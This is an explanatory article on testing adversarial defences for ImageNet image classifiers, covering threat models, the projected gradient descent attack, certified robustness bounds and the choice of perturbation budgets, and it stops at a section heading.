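# Testing adversarial defences on ImageNet-scale image classifiers with projected gradient descent attacks

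## What does a robust accuracy figure measure?

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Small, deliberate changes to the picture can make it return the wrong label. Since 2013 researchers have proposed many defences, which are ways of training a network or processing its input so that such changes cause fewer errors. They usually test a defence by attacking it with a search algorithm, which they run on each test image. The most common choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the pixels in a direction that raises the classifier's error while keeping the total change small. The share of images that the classifier still labels correctly is its robust accuracy, which some papers call adversarial accuracy. This figure depends on the quality of the search as well as on the classifier,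 and a number of published defences have had high figures because the search was poor.

### Classifiers and adversarial examples

The standard large benchmark is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, some as similar as two breeds of terrier. Networks train on about 1.28 million of these images, and researchers measure accuracy on a separate validation set of 50,000. A typical network takes each photograph at 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each input is 150,528 numbers.

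From those numbers the network computes 1,000 raw scores, the logits, one for each class. The class with the highest logit is the answer. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Suppose a toy classifier with three classes outputs logits of 5, 3 and 0, and the first class is correct. Softmax gives that class a probability of about 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If a change to the image moves the logits to 3.5, 4 and 0, the probability drops to 0.37, the loss rises to 0.99 and the classifier wrongly picks the second class.

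An attacker can therefore use hill climbing, changing the pixels to increase the loss, but a higher loss does not always cause an error. If the loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), the correct class has more than half the probability, so the classifier must choose it. With 1,000 classes, only a loss above log 1,000 (about 6.9) guarantees a wrong answer. Between these two values, the answer can be right or wrong.

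Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible change, computed by maximising the prediction error, could make a network misclassify an image, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. They named the altered inputs adversarial examples. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Biggio and colleagues independently reached a similar result at about the same time. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the changes as "small but intentionally worst-case". Random noise of the same size rarely causes a misclassification, so an attacker has to search for a change that does.

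### The rules of the attack

Every defence fails against an attacker with no limits, who could replace a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a dog. A robustness claim therefore needs a threat model that states what the attacker knows, may change and is trying to achieve. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a robustness claim without a threat model is either impossible to falsify or trivially false.

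The main distinction in attacker knowledge is between white-box attacks, which can use everything about the model, including its gradients, and black-box attacks, which can at most query the model and observe its outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing defences against white-box attacks, following the cryptographic principle that security should not depend on keeping an algorithm secret. A defence that is robust to white-box attackers is also robust to black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold.

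Robust accuracy also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, which is harder. Testing a defence only against targeted attacks therefore supports a weaker claim of robustness, as Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) point out in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Targeted attacks are also measured by their success rate, the share of images that the classifier gives the chosen label. This rate and robust accuracy need not add up to 100%, because the classifier can give an image a label that is neither correct nor the attacker's choice.

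Most work on images limits the size of the change with a norm budget, written ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no single colour value may move by more than ε, so a budget of 2/255 allows a move of up to two levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Under the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed ε. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers need not respect either limit, but they defend norm budgets on the grounds that a classifier that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

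### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy now has an exact definition. For a classifier f and n test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, it is

RA(ε) = (1/n) × the number of images i for which f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ with ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Brau and colleagues state the same definition as a probability over the distribution the images are drawn from. An image that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation counts as a failure, so robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy at ε = 0 and cannot rise as ε grows.

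Nobody can try every allowed change to an image. Even if the attacker may use only whole colour levels, a budget of 2/255 leaves up to five choices for each of 150,528 values. Some exact methods avoid trying every combination, but the problem they solve is NP-complete for common networks, and Brau and colleagues consider them infeasible for networks of interesting size. Evaluators instead search for a change that causes a misclassification. Finding one proves that the image is not robust, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is, because a better search might have succeeded.

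Suppose a classifier is robust on 60 of 100 test images, and for each of the other 40, some allowed change causes an error. A weak attack finds such a change for only 25 of the 40, so the reported robust accuracy is 75%. This is a valid upper bound, but it is 15 points above the true robust accuracy. A longer search then breaks another 12 images and lowers the figure to 63%. No attack can lower it below 60%, because no allowed change causes an error on the remaining 60 images.

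*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls this kind of gap a model's obscurity to the attack. A larger test set does not shrink it, because the error from a weak attack always favours the defence, whereas the sampling errors in ordinary test accuracy go in both directions and average out.

A defence that scores well under one attack can fall to almost zero under a stronger one. Uesato and colleagues took three ImageNet defences that scored 75%, 36% and 15% under the kind of attack their inventors had used, with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. Stronger attacks reduced these scores to 0%, under 1% and 0%. The original ranking was also uninformative, since the defences that had scored 75% and 15% both fell to 0%. A frequent cause of such collapses is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead attacks although adversarial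 examples still exist.

### Certified lower bounds

Certified accuracy gives a lower bound on true robust accuracy. It is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no change within a given radius can alter the classifier's answer for that image. If 45 of the 100 images in the example above met both conditions, and the classifier still labelled 63 correctly under the best attack, the true robust accuracy would lie between 45% and 63%. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that methods for computing lower bounds did not yet scale to ImageNet, so evaluators had only upper bounds there at the time.

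Two approaches have since produced substantial ImageNet figures, both for the ℓ2 norm. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a form of randomised smoothing that adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote over the network's answers. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the vote shares cannot change much. If the winning class has probability p under noise of standard deviation σ, no change with an ℓ2 norm below σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the winner, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, that radius is about 1.16. Because p is estimated from a finite sample, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, commonly set at 0.1%. The guarantee applies only to the voting procedure, and the network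 on its own may still be easy to fool.

Lipschitz networks give deterministic certificates. Their layers are designed so that an input change moves the logits by at most a known constant L times the change's length, with both distances measured in the ℓ2 norm. If the top logit exceeds the runner-up by a margin m, no input change shorter than m/(L√2) can change the predicted class. Computing this radius takes one forward pass.

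*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales a Lipschitz network to two billion parameters. Among smoothing methods, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses the noise level separately for each image. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) removes the noise with a diffusion model before classifying and trains the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes.

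| Source | Type of guarantee | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | deterministic | 36/255 (0.14) | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| Hu and colleagues | deterministic | 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | probabilistic | 0.5 | 60.6% | 74.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | probabilistic | 1.0 | 48.0% | 74.0% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | probabilistic | 0.5 | 74% | 79% |
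| Hedayatnia and colleagues | probabilistic | 1.0 | 64% | 79% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | probabilistic | 3.0 | 29% | 68% |

Smoothing does much better at radius 1.0, but the comparison is rough. The smoothing results build on large pretrained classifiers and diffusion models, and Hedayatnia and colleagues ran certification on only 100 images, so their 64% has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

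These radii are also small next to the budgets in many attack papers. Changing all 150,528 colour values by 2/255 produces a change of ℓ2 length 3.0, at the far end of the table. "Adversarial Logit Pairing", a 2018 paper, proposed a defence that penalises differences between the logits of an image and of its adversarial version, and made its ImageNet claim at a budget of 16/255. Changing every value by that much gives a length of about 24. These certificates don't cover ℓ∞ budgets of that size, so evaluators still depend on attacks for them.

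Attacks can also be used to check the certificates themselves, because a certifier is software and can contain mistakes. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed certifier that certified a model as robust on 98.42% of the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, even though adversarial examples existed inside the certified radius. If a certifier is sound, the certified accuracy cannot exceed the model's accuracy under an attack with the same budget. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran this check in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* using AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, and their certificates passed at every budget they tried.

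### Training against the attack

The most durable empirical defence, adversarial training, puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its objective as

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, L for the loss, δ for the change to the image and S for the set of changes that the threat model allows. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed change that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the changed images.

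If adversarial training computed the inner maximum exactly and the resulting loss were close to zero, no allowed attack could succeed on the training images. In practice, training approximates the maximum with a few steps of PGD, so it minimises a loss lower than the true worst-case loss. PGD has the same weakness when used for evaluation. A network trained against a weak attack may resist that attack but still be fooled by a stronger one, and the training loss alone doesn't show whether this has happened.

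### What ImageNet's size costs

Each step of PGD needs one forward pass through the network and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack therefore takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, which is already computationally demanding on ImageNet. Measuring plain accuracy on the validation set takes 50,000 forward passes, whereas a 1,000-step attack on the same images takes 50 million forward and 50 million backward passes, and each restart adds as many again.

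Larger images also help the attacker. In a purely linear model with weights wᵢ, moving every input value by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by ε Σ|wᵢ|. An ImageNet input has 49 times as many values as one from CIFAR-10, a popular set of 32-by-32 images in ten classes, so with weights of similar size the same ε shifts the score much further. Even on CIFAR-10, Brau and colleagues put the best empirical result at 74% robust accuracy, after training on 300 million generated images with more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

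Certification by smoothing is slower still, since each image needs thousands of noisy copies. Using 10,000 copies per image, Sun and colleagues measured 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for standard smoothing on one high-end graphics card. At that pace 50,000 images would take eight days, and ImageNet's larger images and networks take longer. This is why *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) covers just 250 validation images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) cuts the computation nearly tenfold by replacing much of the sampling with an analytic approximation. Lipschitz networks take little computation to certify but a lot to train. Hu and colleagues needed two machines with eight H100 processors each for their largest model, and they lacked the computing power to run their scaling experiments on more than 400 of the 1,000 classes.

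## How does a projected gradient descent attack work?

Training a network and attacking it both use backpropagation. In training, backpropagation computes how the loss would change with each weight, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes how the loss would change with each pixel value, and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. These per-pixel rates of change make up the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL. PGD has "descent" in its name because most optimisation problems are minimisations, but the attack increases the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.

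Gradient-based attacks are older than PGD. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared at a 2013 conference, used gradients to evade several common kinds of classifier, including support vector machines and neural networks. The version that led to PGD came in 2014 and takes a single step.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues compute the gradient once and move every pixel value by the whole budget, in whichever direction raises the loss:

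x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function returns +1 for a positive entry, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero, so a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a huge gradient. That looks wasteful, but it is the best possible step under the ℓ∞ norm if the loss is close to linear around the image. Write g for the gradient and δ for the change. Then

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

The ℓ∞ constraint only limits each δᵢ to the range from −ε to ε, so the attacker can choose each one independently. The largest value gᵢδᵢ can take is ε|gᵢ|, at δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ). Choosing this value for every pixel raises the linear approximation of the loss by ε Σ|gᵢ|, the most that any allowed change can raise it.

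An ℓ2 constraint limits the combined size of the changes to all pixels, so changing one pixel more leaves less room to change the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best change is proportional to the gradient g, δ = ε g/‖g‖₂, and raises the loss by ε‖g‖₂ to first order.

For three pixels with gradient (0.05, −0.01, 0.002) and a budget of 2, the sign step (2, −2, 2) raises the linear approximation by 0.124. Scaling the gradient until its largest entry reaches the ℓ∞ limit gives (2, −0.4, 0.08), which raises it by only 0.104. But the sign step has an ℓ2 length of 3.46, so it would exceed an ℓ2 budget of 2. The best step within that budget is about (1.96, −0.39, 0.08), for a gain of 0.102.

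Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the fast gradient sign method is exact for logistic regression, a two-class model with a linear score. Their example model distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, which the attack raised to 99% at ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Deep networks are only roughly linear, and only over short distances, so a gradient computed at the clean image can point the wrong way a few colour levels further on. A single full-sized step cannot correct for this. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained was 56.1% accurate under the fast gradient sign method and 45.8% accurate under 20 steps of PGD with the same budget of 8/255.

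### From one step to many

The obvious remedy is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method. They started at the clean image, moved each pixel value by one colour level per step and clipped the result back into the budget ε after each step. Their rule of thumb for the number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. This lets a value reach the edge of its allowed range with a few steps to spare.

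Kurakin and colleagues compared the two methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using a standard Inception v3 network. The one-step method halved accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but increasing the budget made little further difference until ε passed 32. They attribute this to the method adding what amounts to stronger and stronger noise, which eventually makes the image unrecognisable to people too. The iterative method made finer changes and fooled the network more often at budgets below 48.

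Mądry and colleagues added a random start, so their attack runs the basic iterative method from a random point inside the budget, as Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) describe it in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. The random start makes restarts useful because a run from a new point may reach a different local maximum of the loss. Against a deterministic network, a second run from the clean image would repeat the first exactly.

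Mądry and colleagues also recognised the procedure as projected gradient descent, a standard algorithm for constrained optimisation. It therefore works for any set of allowed changes onto which one can project.

### The algorithm

The attack takes one image x with correct label y, an ℓ∞ budget ε, a step size α and a fixed number of steps, and runs as follows.

1. **Random start.** Add a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value, and clip the result to the valid range from 0 to 255. Call this image x₀.
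2. **Gradient.** Run the current image xₜ through the network, compute the loss and backpropagate to the pixels to get gₜ.
3. **Step.** Compute v = xₜ + α sign(gₜ).
4. **Projection.** Wherever v differs from the original image x by more than ε, move it back to the nearest allowed value.
5. **Clipping.** Replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 255 with 255. The result is xₜ₊₁.
6. **Keeping the best.** Store xₜ₊₁ if it fools the classifier or, if no image has done so yet, if its loss is the highest so far.
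7. **Repetition.** Return to the second step until the steps run out, then output the stored image.

Many implementations leave out the sixth step. The loop in Torchattacks, an open-source attack library, keeps only the current image, so a run can find a misclassified image but return a correctly classified one. Storing the best image adds almost no computation, because the next gradient computation needs the same forward pass. Croce and Hein's improved version of PGD, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), stores the best image and also returns to it whenever it reduces the step size.

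A targeted attack uses the same loop but changes the image to reduce the loss for a chosen wrong label. This raises the probability of that label, whereas an untargeted attack only lowers the probability of the correct one.

### Projection in the two norms

Projection means moving to the nearest allowed point. Under the ℓ∞ norm each pixel value has its own interval, so the projection of v treats the values one at a time:

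Π(v)ᵢ = min(xᵢ + ε, max(xᵢ − ε, vᵢ))

Under the ℓ2 norm the allowed set is a ball around x. A point inside the ball stays where it is, and a point outside moves straight towards x until it reaches the surface:

Π(v) = x + (v − x) · min(1, ε/‖v − x‖₂)

For example, the change (4, −4, 4) has an ℓ2 length of 6.93. If the ℓ2 budget is 4, projection multiplies every entry by 4/6.93, or 0.577, which gives (2.31, −2.31, 2.31).

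Each norm has its own step as well. The full updates, before clipping to valid pixel values, are

ℓ∞: xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(gₜ))

ℓ2: xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α gₜ/‖gₜ‖₂)

Clipping after projection never breaks the budget, because the original image has valid pixel values and so clipping never moves a value further from its original. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the two operations together give the nearest point that satisfies both limits, but under ℓ2 they may not.

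The argument for using the sign applies to a single step on a linear approximation, so the sign may not be the best choice over a whole run. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) object that the sign discards the gradient's magnitudes. They use the raw gradient instead, and report that this beats PGD in various settings without extra computation. According to the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), their method works by recasting the constrained search as an unconstrained one. Mądry and colleagues preferred the sign because it makes the step size easier to choose. Every pixel moves by exactly α however steep the loss is, unless its gradient is zero.

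### An example with three pixels

In a small example, an attack on a three-pixel image with values (100, 150, 200) has an ℓ∞ budget of 4 and a step size of 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example starts the attack at the clean image and assumes the gradient has the signs (+, −, +) at every step.

| Step | After the gradient step | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| start | | (100, 150, 200) |
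| 1 | (102, 148, 202) | (102, 148, 202) |
| 2 | (104, 146, 204) | (104, 146, 204) |
| 3 | (106, 144, 206) | (104, 146, 204) |
| 4 | (106, 144, 206) | (104, 146, 204) |

After two steps, every pixel is at the edge of its range. Projection has no effect until step 3, and from then on it undoes each step completely. The fast gradient sign method would have reached (104, 146, 204) in one step. PGD can improve on that method only when the gradient's signs change between steps.

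With a random start, a pixel may begin at one edge of its range and have to reach the other. It must then move 2ε, which takes four steps here instead of two.

Now suppose that the second pixel's sign flips at each step, starting with −, while the other two stay positive.

| Step | Signs | After the gradient step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | (100, 150, 200) |
| 1 | (+, −, +) | (102, 148, 202) | (102, 148, 202) |
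| 2 | (+, +, +) | (104, 150, 204) | (104, 150, 204) |
| 3 | (+, −, +) | (106, 148, 206) | (104, 148, 204) |
| 4 | (+, +, +) | (106, 150, 206) | (104, 150, 204) |

The second pixel bounces between 148 and 150, and after four steps it is back where it began. This happens when the step is too large to land on a peak in the loss. If the peak is at 148.8 and the loss falls off evenly on both sides, the gradient moves the pixel down from 150 and back up from 148, so more steps don't help. A step size of 1 would take the pixel to 149, only 0.2 from the peak. Keeping the best image also helps a little, because 148 is closer to the peak than 150, and a run with an even number of steps would otherwise return 150.

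In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) measures the cosine similarity between successive gradients to detect this kind of oscillation. Values near 1 mean a steady direction, and negative values mean the search is going back and forth. The measure can miss oscillation in a minority of pixels. If the three gradient entries above were equal in size, the similarity would be +1/3 at every step even though one pixel was making no progress. A steady direction also doesn't indicate a robust model, since Durgule found similar patterns in adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracies differed substantially. These networks classified small grey images of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset.

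### Is PGD a "universal" first-order adversary?

Gradient ascent climbs to a local maximum, and a neural network's loss can have many local maxima inside the perturbation budget. The algorithm does not guarantee that the one it finds is close to the highest. Mądry and colleagues argued that this hardly matters in practice. They called PGD a "universal" adversary among first-order attacks, which use the loss and its gradient but no higher derivatives, and conjectured that no such attack would find significantly higher maxima than PGD. If that is correct, a network that withstands PGD would also withstand all other first-order attacks.

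Madry et al. ran PGD many times on the same image. In 20 runs from random starting points, the loss rose in much the same way each time and soon levelled off. For five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, they used up to 100,000 starting points and let each run continue until the loss plateaued. The final losses formed a narrow cluster without outliers, for ordinary networks as well as adversarially trained ones. The maxima lay about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, so the runs had not all found the same one. The loss seemed to have many local maxima of nearly equal height, so it made little difference which one an attack reached.

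Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that much higher, isolated maxima might exist, but expected them to be hard to find with first-order methods. They compared this with cryptography, where a cipher only has to resist attackers with realistic computing power.

The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own networks. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, replaced PGD's uniformly random starts with starts chosen to produce varied logits. With the same amount of computation, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network fell from 46.06% to 44.45%. The same change lowered an adversarially trained ImageNet network's accuracy from 43.5% to 42.3%, so ordinary PGD had missed only a few successful attacks in each case.

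The experiment also weakens the original evidence. Tashiro and colleagues measured how far apart the logits were at different starting points for a robust CIFAR-10 network. The average distance was 0.38 for uniformly random starts and 6.41 for starts chosen by their method. So 100,000 random starts may all produce nearly the same logits, which makes it less surprising that they end at similar losses. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) adds that PGD-type updates tend to move towards the same local optimum. Similar final losses can therefore mean either that the local maxima are equally high or that the search stays in one part of the loss surface.

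The regularity of the landscape also depends on the problem. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) simulated attacks on two-layer networks with two-dimensional inputs. When the inputs were small, PGD escaped poor starting regions within a few steps, even at large budgets. Larger inputs produced a more rugged surface where escape took many steps, and only a smaller budget made the surface smooth again. These are toy networks, but they show that the behaviour Mądry and colleagues saw isn't a general property of neural networks.

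The clearest counterexample comes from MNIST, one of the two datasets behind the claim. Mosbach and colleagues tested clean logit pairing, which penalises differences between the logits of randomly paired, unaltered training images. They attacked a network trained this way and an adversarially trained one, using a budget of 76.5/255 for each.

| PGD setting | Clean logit pairing | Adversarial training |
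|---|---|---|
| 40 steps of 2.55, one run | 62.4% | 95.2% |
| 200 steps of 50, one run | 29.1% | 92.7% |
| 200 steps of 50, 10,000 restarts | 4.1% | 88.0% |

On the adversarially trained network, 10,000 restarts lowered accuracy by less than five points more than a single long run did. On the network trained with a logit penalty, they removed most of the remaining accuracy. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses for individual images and found that, for some, the attack reached a loss above 2.3 only from a good starting point. With ten classes, a loss above that level guarantees an error. These are the rare high maxima that Mądry and colleagues had not seen in their experiments. The logit penalty had distorted the loss surface, which is a form of gradient masking.

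Kannan and colleagues cited the universality claim when they chose PGD as the basis for adversarial logit pairing, and then applied it to ImageNet. The evidence for the claim didn't cover that case, because it came from inputs of 784 and 3,072 values and from networks trained without a logit penalty. The attack runs also continued until the loss stopped rising, so they don't support using an attack that stops earlier.

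## How large a perturbation should the attacker be allowed?

Most PGD settings affect how well the attack searches. Extra steps or restarts can bring the reported robust accuracy closer to the true value without changing it. Raising the norm budget ε changes the true value. A classifier with 40% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 may have less than 10% at ε = 16/255, and both figures can be correct.

### From 16/255 to 4/255

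Much of the ImageNet work between 2017 and 2019 used an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu et al., 2020) compared eight ImageNet models. Three of them used robust training methods, including adversarial logit pairing, and all three were designed for 16/255. The usual budgets today are 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 3.0 in ℓ2, for pixel values between 0 and 1. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis et al., 2026) uses both as reference values.

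Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) argued against the larger perturbation budget in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*. They attacked adversarially trained networks, networks with a "feature denoising" component, and networks trained by their own method, which penalises sharp bends in the loss surface near the training images. They used 1,000 images and attacked each network with the perturbation budget it was trained for.

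| Method | Budget | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy, untargeted | Success rate, random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 4/255 | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| Feature denoising | 4/255 | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| Local linearity | 4/255 | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training | 16/255 | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| Feature denoising | 16/255 | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| Local linearity | 16/255 | 51.2% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

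At 16/255, the untargeted attack left all three methods within 1.4 points (14 images) of each other, so it barely distinguished them. At 4/255, the random-target attack almost never succeeded, so its results were uninformative. An evaluator who wants a figure well away from both 0% and 100% will therefore tend to pair 16/255 with targeted attacks and 4/255 with untargeted ones.

Qin and colleagues also looked at the attacked images. At 16/255, these seemed to have parts of objects from other classes superimposed on them. The changes were no longer imperceptible, and they concluded that the budget was probably too large.

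### What viewers notice

LPIPS and SSIM, two common measures of image similarity, give a rough idea of how visible a budget is. LPIPS is a learned distance that is 0 for identical images, and SSIM is a structural similarity score that is 1 for identical images. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, gives an average LPIPS of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. SSIM at the same budgets is 0.85, 0.63 and 0.47. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), which attacks models that answer questions about pictures, changes of 8/255 have an average LPIPS of 0.067, slightly less than the 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. A minority of these changes are still visible on close inspection. A budget of 4/255 allows changes half as large, so most viewers would probably notice nothing.

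Visibility also depends on the image and the viewer. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election security experts inspected physical adversarial examples and chose 16/255, by majority vote, as an imperceptible level. Qin and colleagues saw pieces of other objects in photographs at the same budget.

A large enough perturbation can change what the picture shows, which is a more serious problem than being visible. If people no longer see a dog in the picture, a classifier that stops labelling it "dog" has not obviously made a mistake. Two experiments with human viewers provide evidence about how large a perturbation must be to have this effect, and their results seem at first to disagree.

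Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two altered versions of one photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. In one experiment, each version was pushed towards a different wrong class. At a budget of 2/255, people chose the version pushed towards the class they were asked about on 52% of trials, against 50% by chance. Even at 16/255, people made few errors when classifying a single image.

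Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found a far larger effect in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They altered animal photographs using PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 30, then showed people each image for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine categories. About 90% of the answers no longer matched the original category when the attack used an adversarially trained network, but people were almost unaffected when it used an ordinary network with the same budget.

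The two studies used perturbations of similar size, so size doesn't explain the difference between their results. On the 256-by-256 images that Veerabadran and colleagues used, changing every pixel value by 16/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 28, close to Gaziv's 30. The choice of network probably matters more, since Gaziv and colleagues saw a large gap between networks within their own experiment. This is a problem for anyone testing defences at 16/255, because robust networks are the kind whose adversarial examples can change what people see.

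Today's budgets look safer on this count. Gaziv and colleagues also tried to push people towards a chosen category, and perturbations from their most effective network had to reach an ℓ2 length of about 9 before the effect passed 10%. A full ℓ∞ change of 4/255 has a smaller ℓ2 length than that, and the ℓ2 budget of 3.0 is a third of it.

### Converting between norms

For any change δ to an image with d colour values,

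‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

A perturbation's ℓ2 norm equals its ℓ∞ norm when only one value changes, and is √d times as large when all d values change by the same amount. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. Changing every value by 4/255 therefore gives an ℓ2 norm of 388 × 4/255, or about 6.1, about twice the usual ℓ2 budget.

An ℓ2 budget of 3.0 and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 each allow changes that the other forbids, so the ℓ2 attack isn't simply the weaker one. Spread evenly, the ℓ2 budget moves each value by only about 2/255, but the attacker can spread it unevenly. It is enough to move about a quarter of the values by 4/255 each and leave the rest alone, or to move nine values across their whole range, which turns three black pixels white. The ℓ∞ budget forbids that last change.

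Scionis and colleagues tested ten ImageNet models under several norms. All ten were adversarially trained for ℓ∞. The robust accuracies below come from AutoAttack on 1,000 images. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all values, so an ℓ∞ perturbation that changes every value by 4/255 would be 59 times the ℓ1 budget of 40.

| Model | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 3.0 | ℓ1, 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3 | 53.9% | 20.3% | 34.5% |
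| I9 | 53.8% | 31.6% | 36.1% |
| I10 | 53.0% | 31.4% | 35.2% |
| I4 | 51.3% | 34.3% | 40.9% |
| I2 | 46.0% | 27.5% | 36.0% |
| I1 | 45.2% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| I8 | 39.1% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| I6 | 32.2% | 4.3% | 6.8% |
| I7 | 29.5% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| I5 | 27.7% | 2.6% | 3.8% |

Every model does worse under ℓ2, although the perturbations are at most half as long as a full ℓ∞ perturbation. I1 and I2 are less than a point apart under ℓ∞, but under ℓ2 I1 drops to 6.5% and I2 to 27.5%. Dong and colleagues concluded that robustness from adversarial training can carry over from ℓ∞ to ℓ2. The results partly support that conclusion for half of these models and hardly support it for the other half.

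### Resolution and pixel scale

An ℓ2 budget also depends on the size of the image. Some networks, such as Inception v3, take 299 by 299 pixel inputs, which have 268,203 values. Changing every value by 4/255 then gives an ℓ2 distance of 8.1, and a budget of 3.0 spread evenly changes each value by 1.5 levels instead of 2. ℓ∞ budgets don't depend on image size, since they limit each value separately.

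Dong and colleagues adjusted for the number of values, d, by dividing the ℓ2 length by √d, which gives the root-mean-square change per value. Their ImageNet budget was √0.001, about 0.032, or eight colour levels. At 224 by 224 pixels, that is an ordinary ℓ2 length of 12.3, about four times today's budget of 3.0. On the same scale, the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 allows about 2.3 levels per value, close to what 3.0 allows on ImageNet.

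Evaluators can also make simpler mistakes with pixel scaling. A budget of 4 on a scale from 0 to 255 is 0.0157 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.0314 on a scale from −1 to 1. An ℓ2 budget of 3.0 on a scale from 0 to 1 is 765 on a scale from 0 to 255. Many ImageNet networks also subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation of about 0.225. If an evaluator applies a budget of 4/255 after that division, the attack can change the actual pixels by only 0.9/255, and the defence looks much stronger than it is.

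### Robust accuracy as a curve

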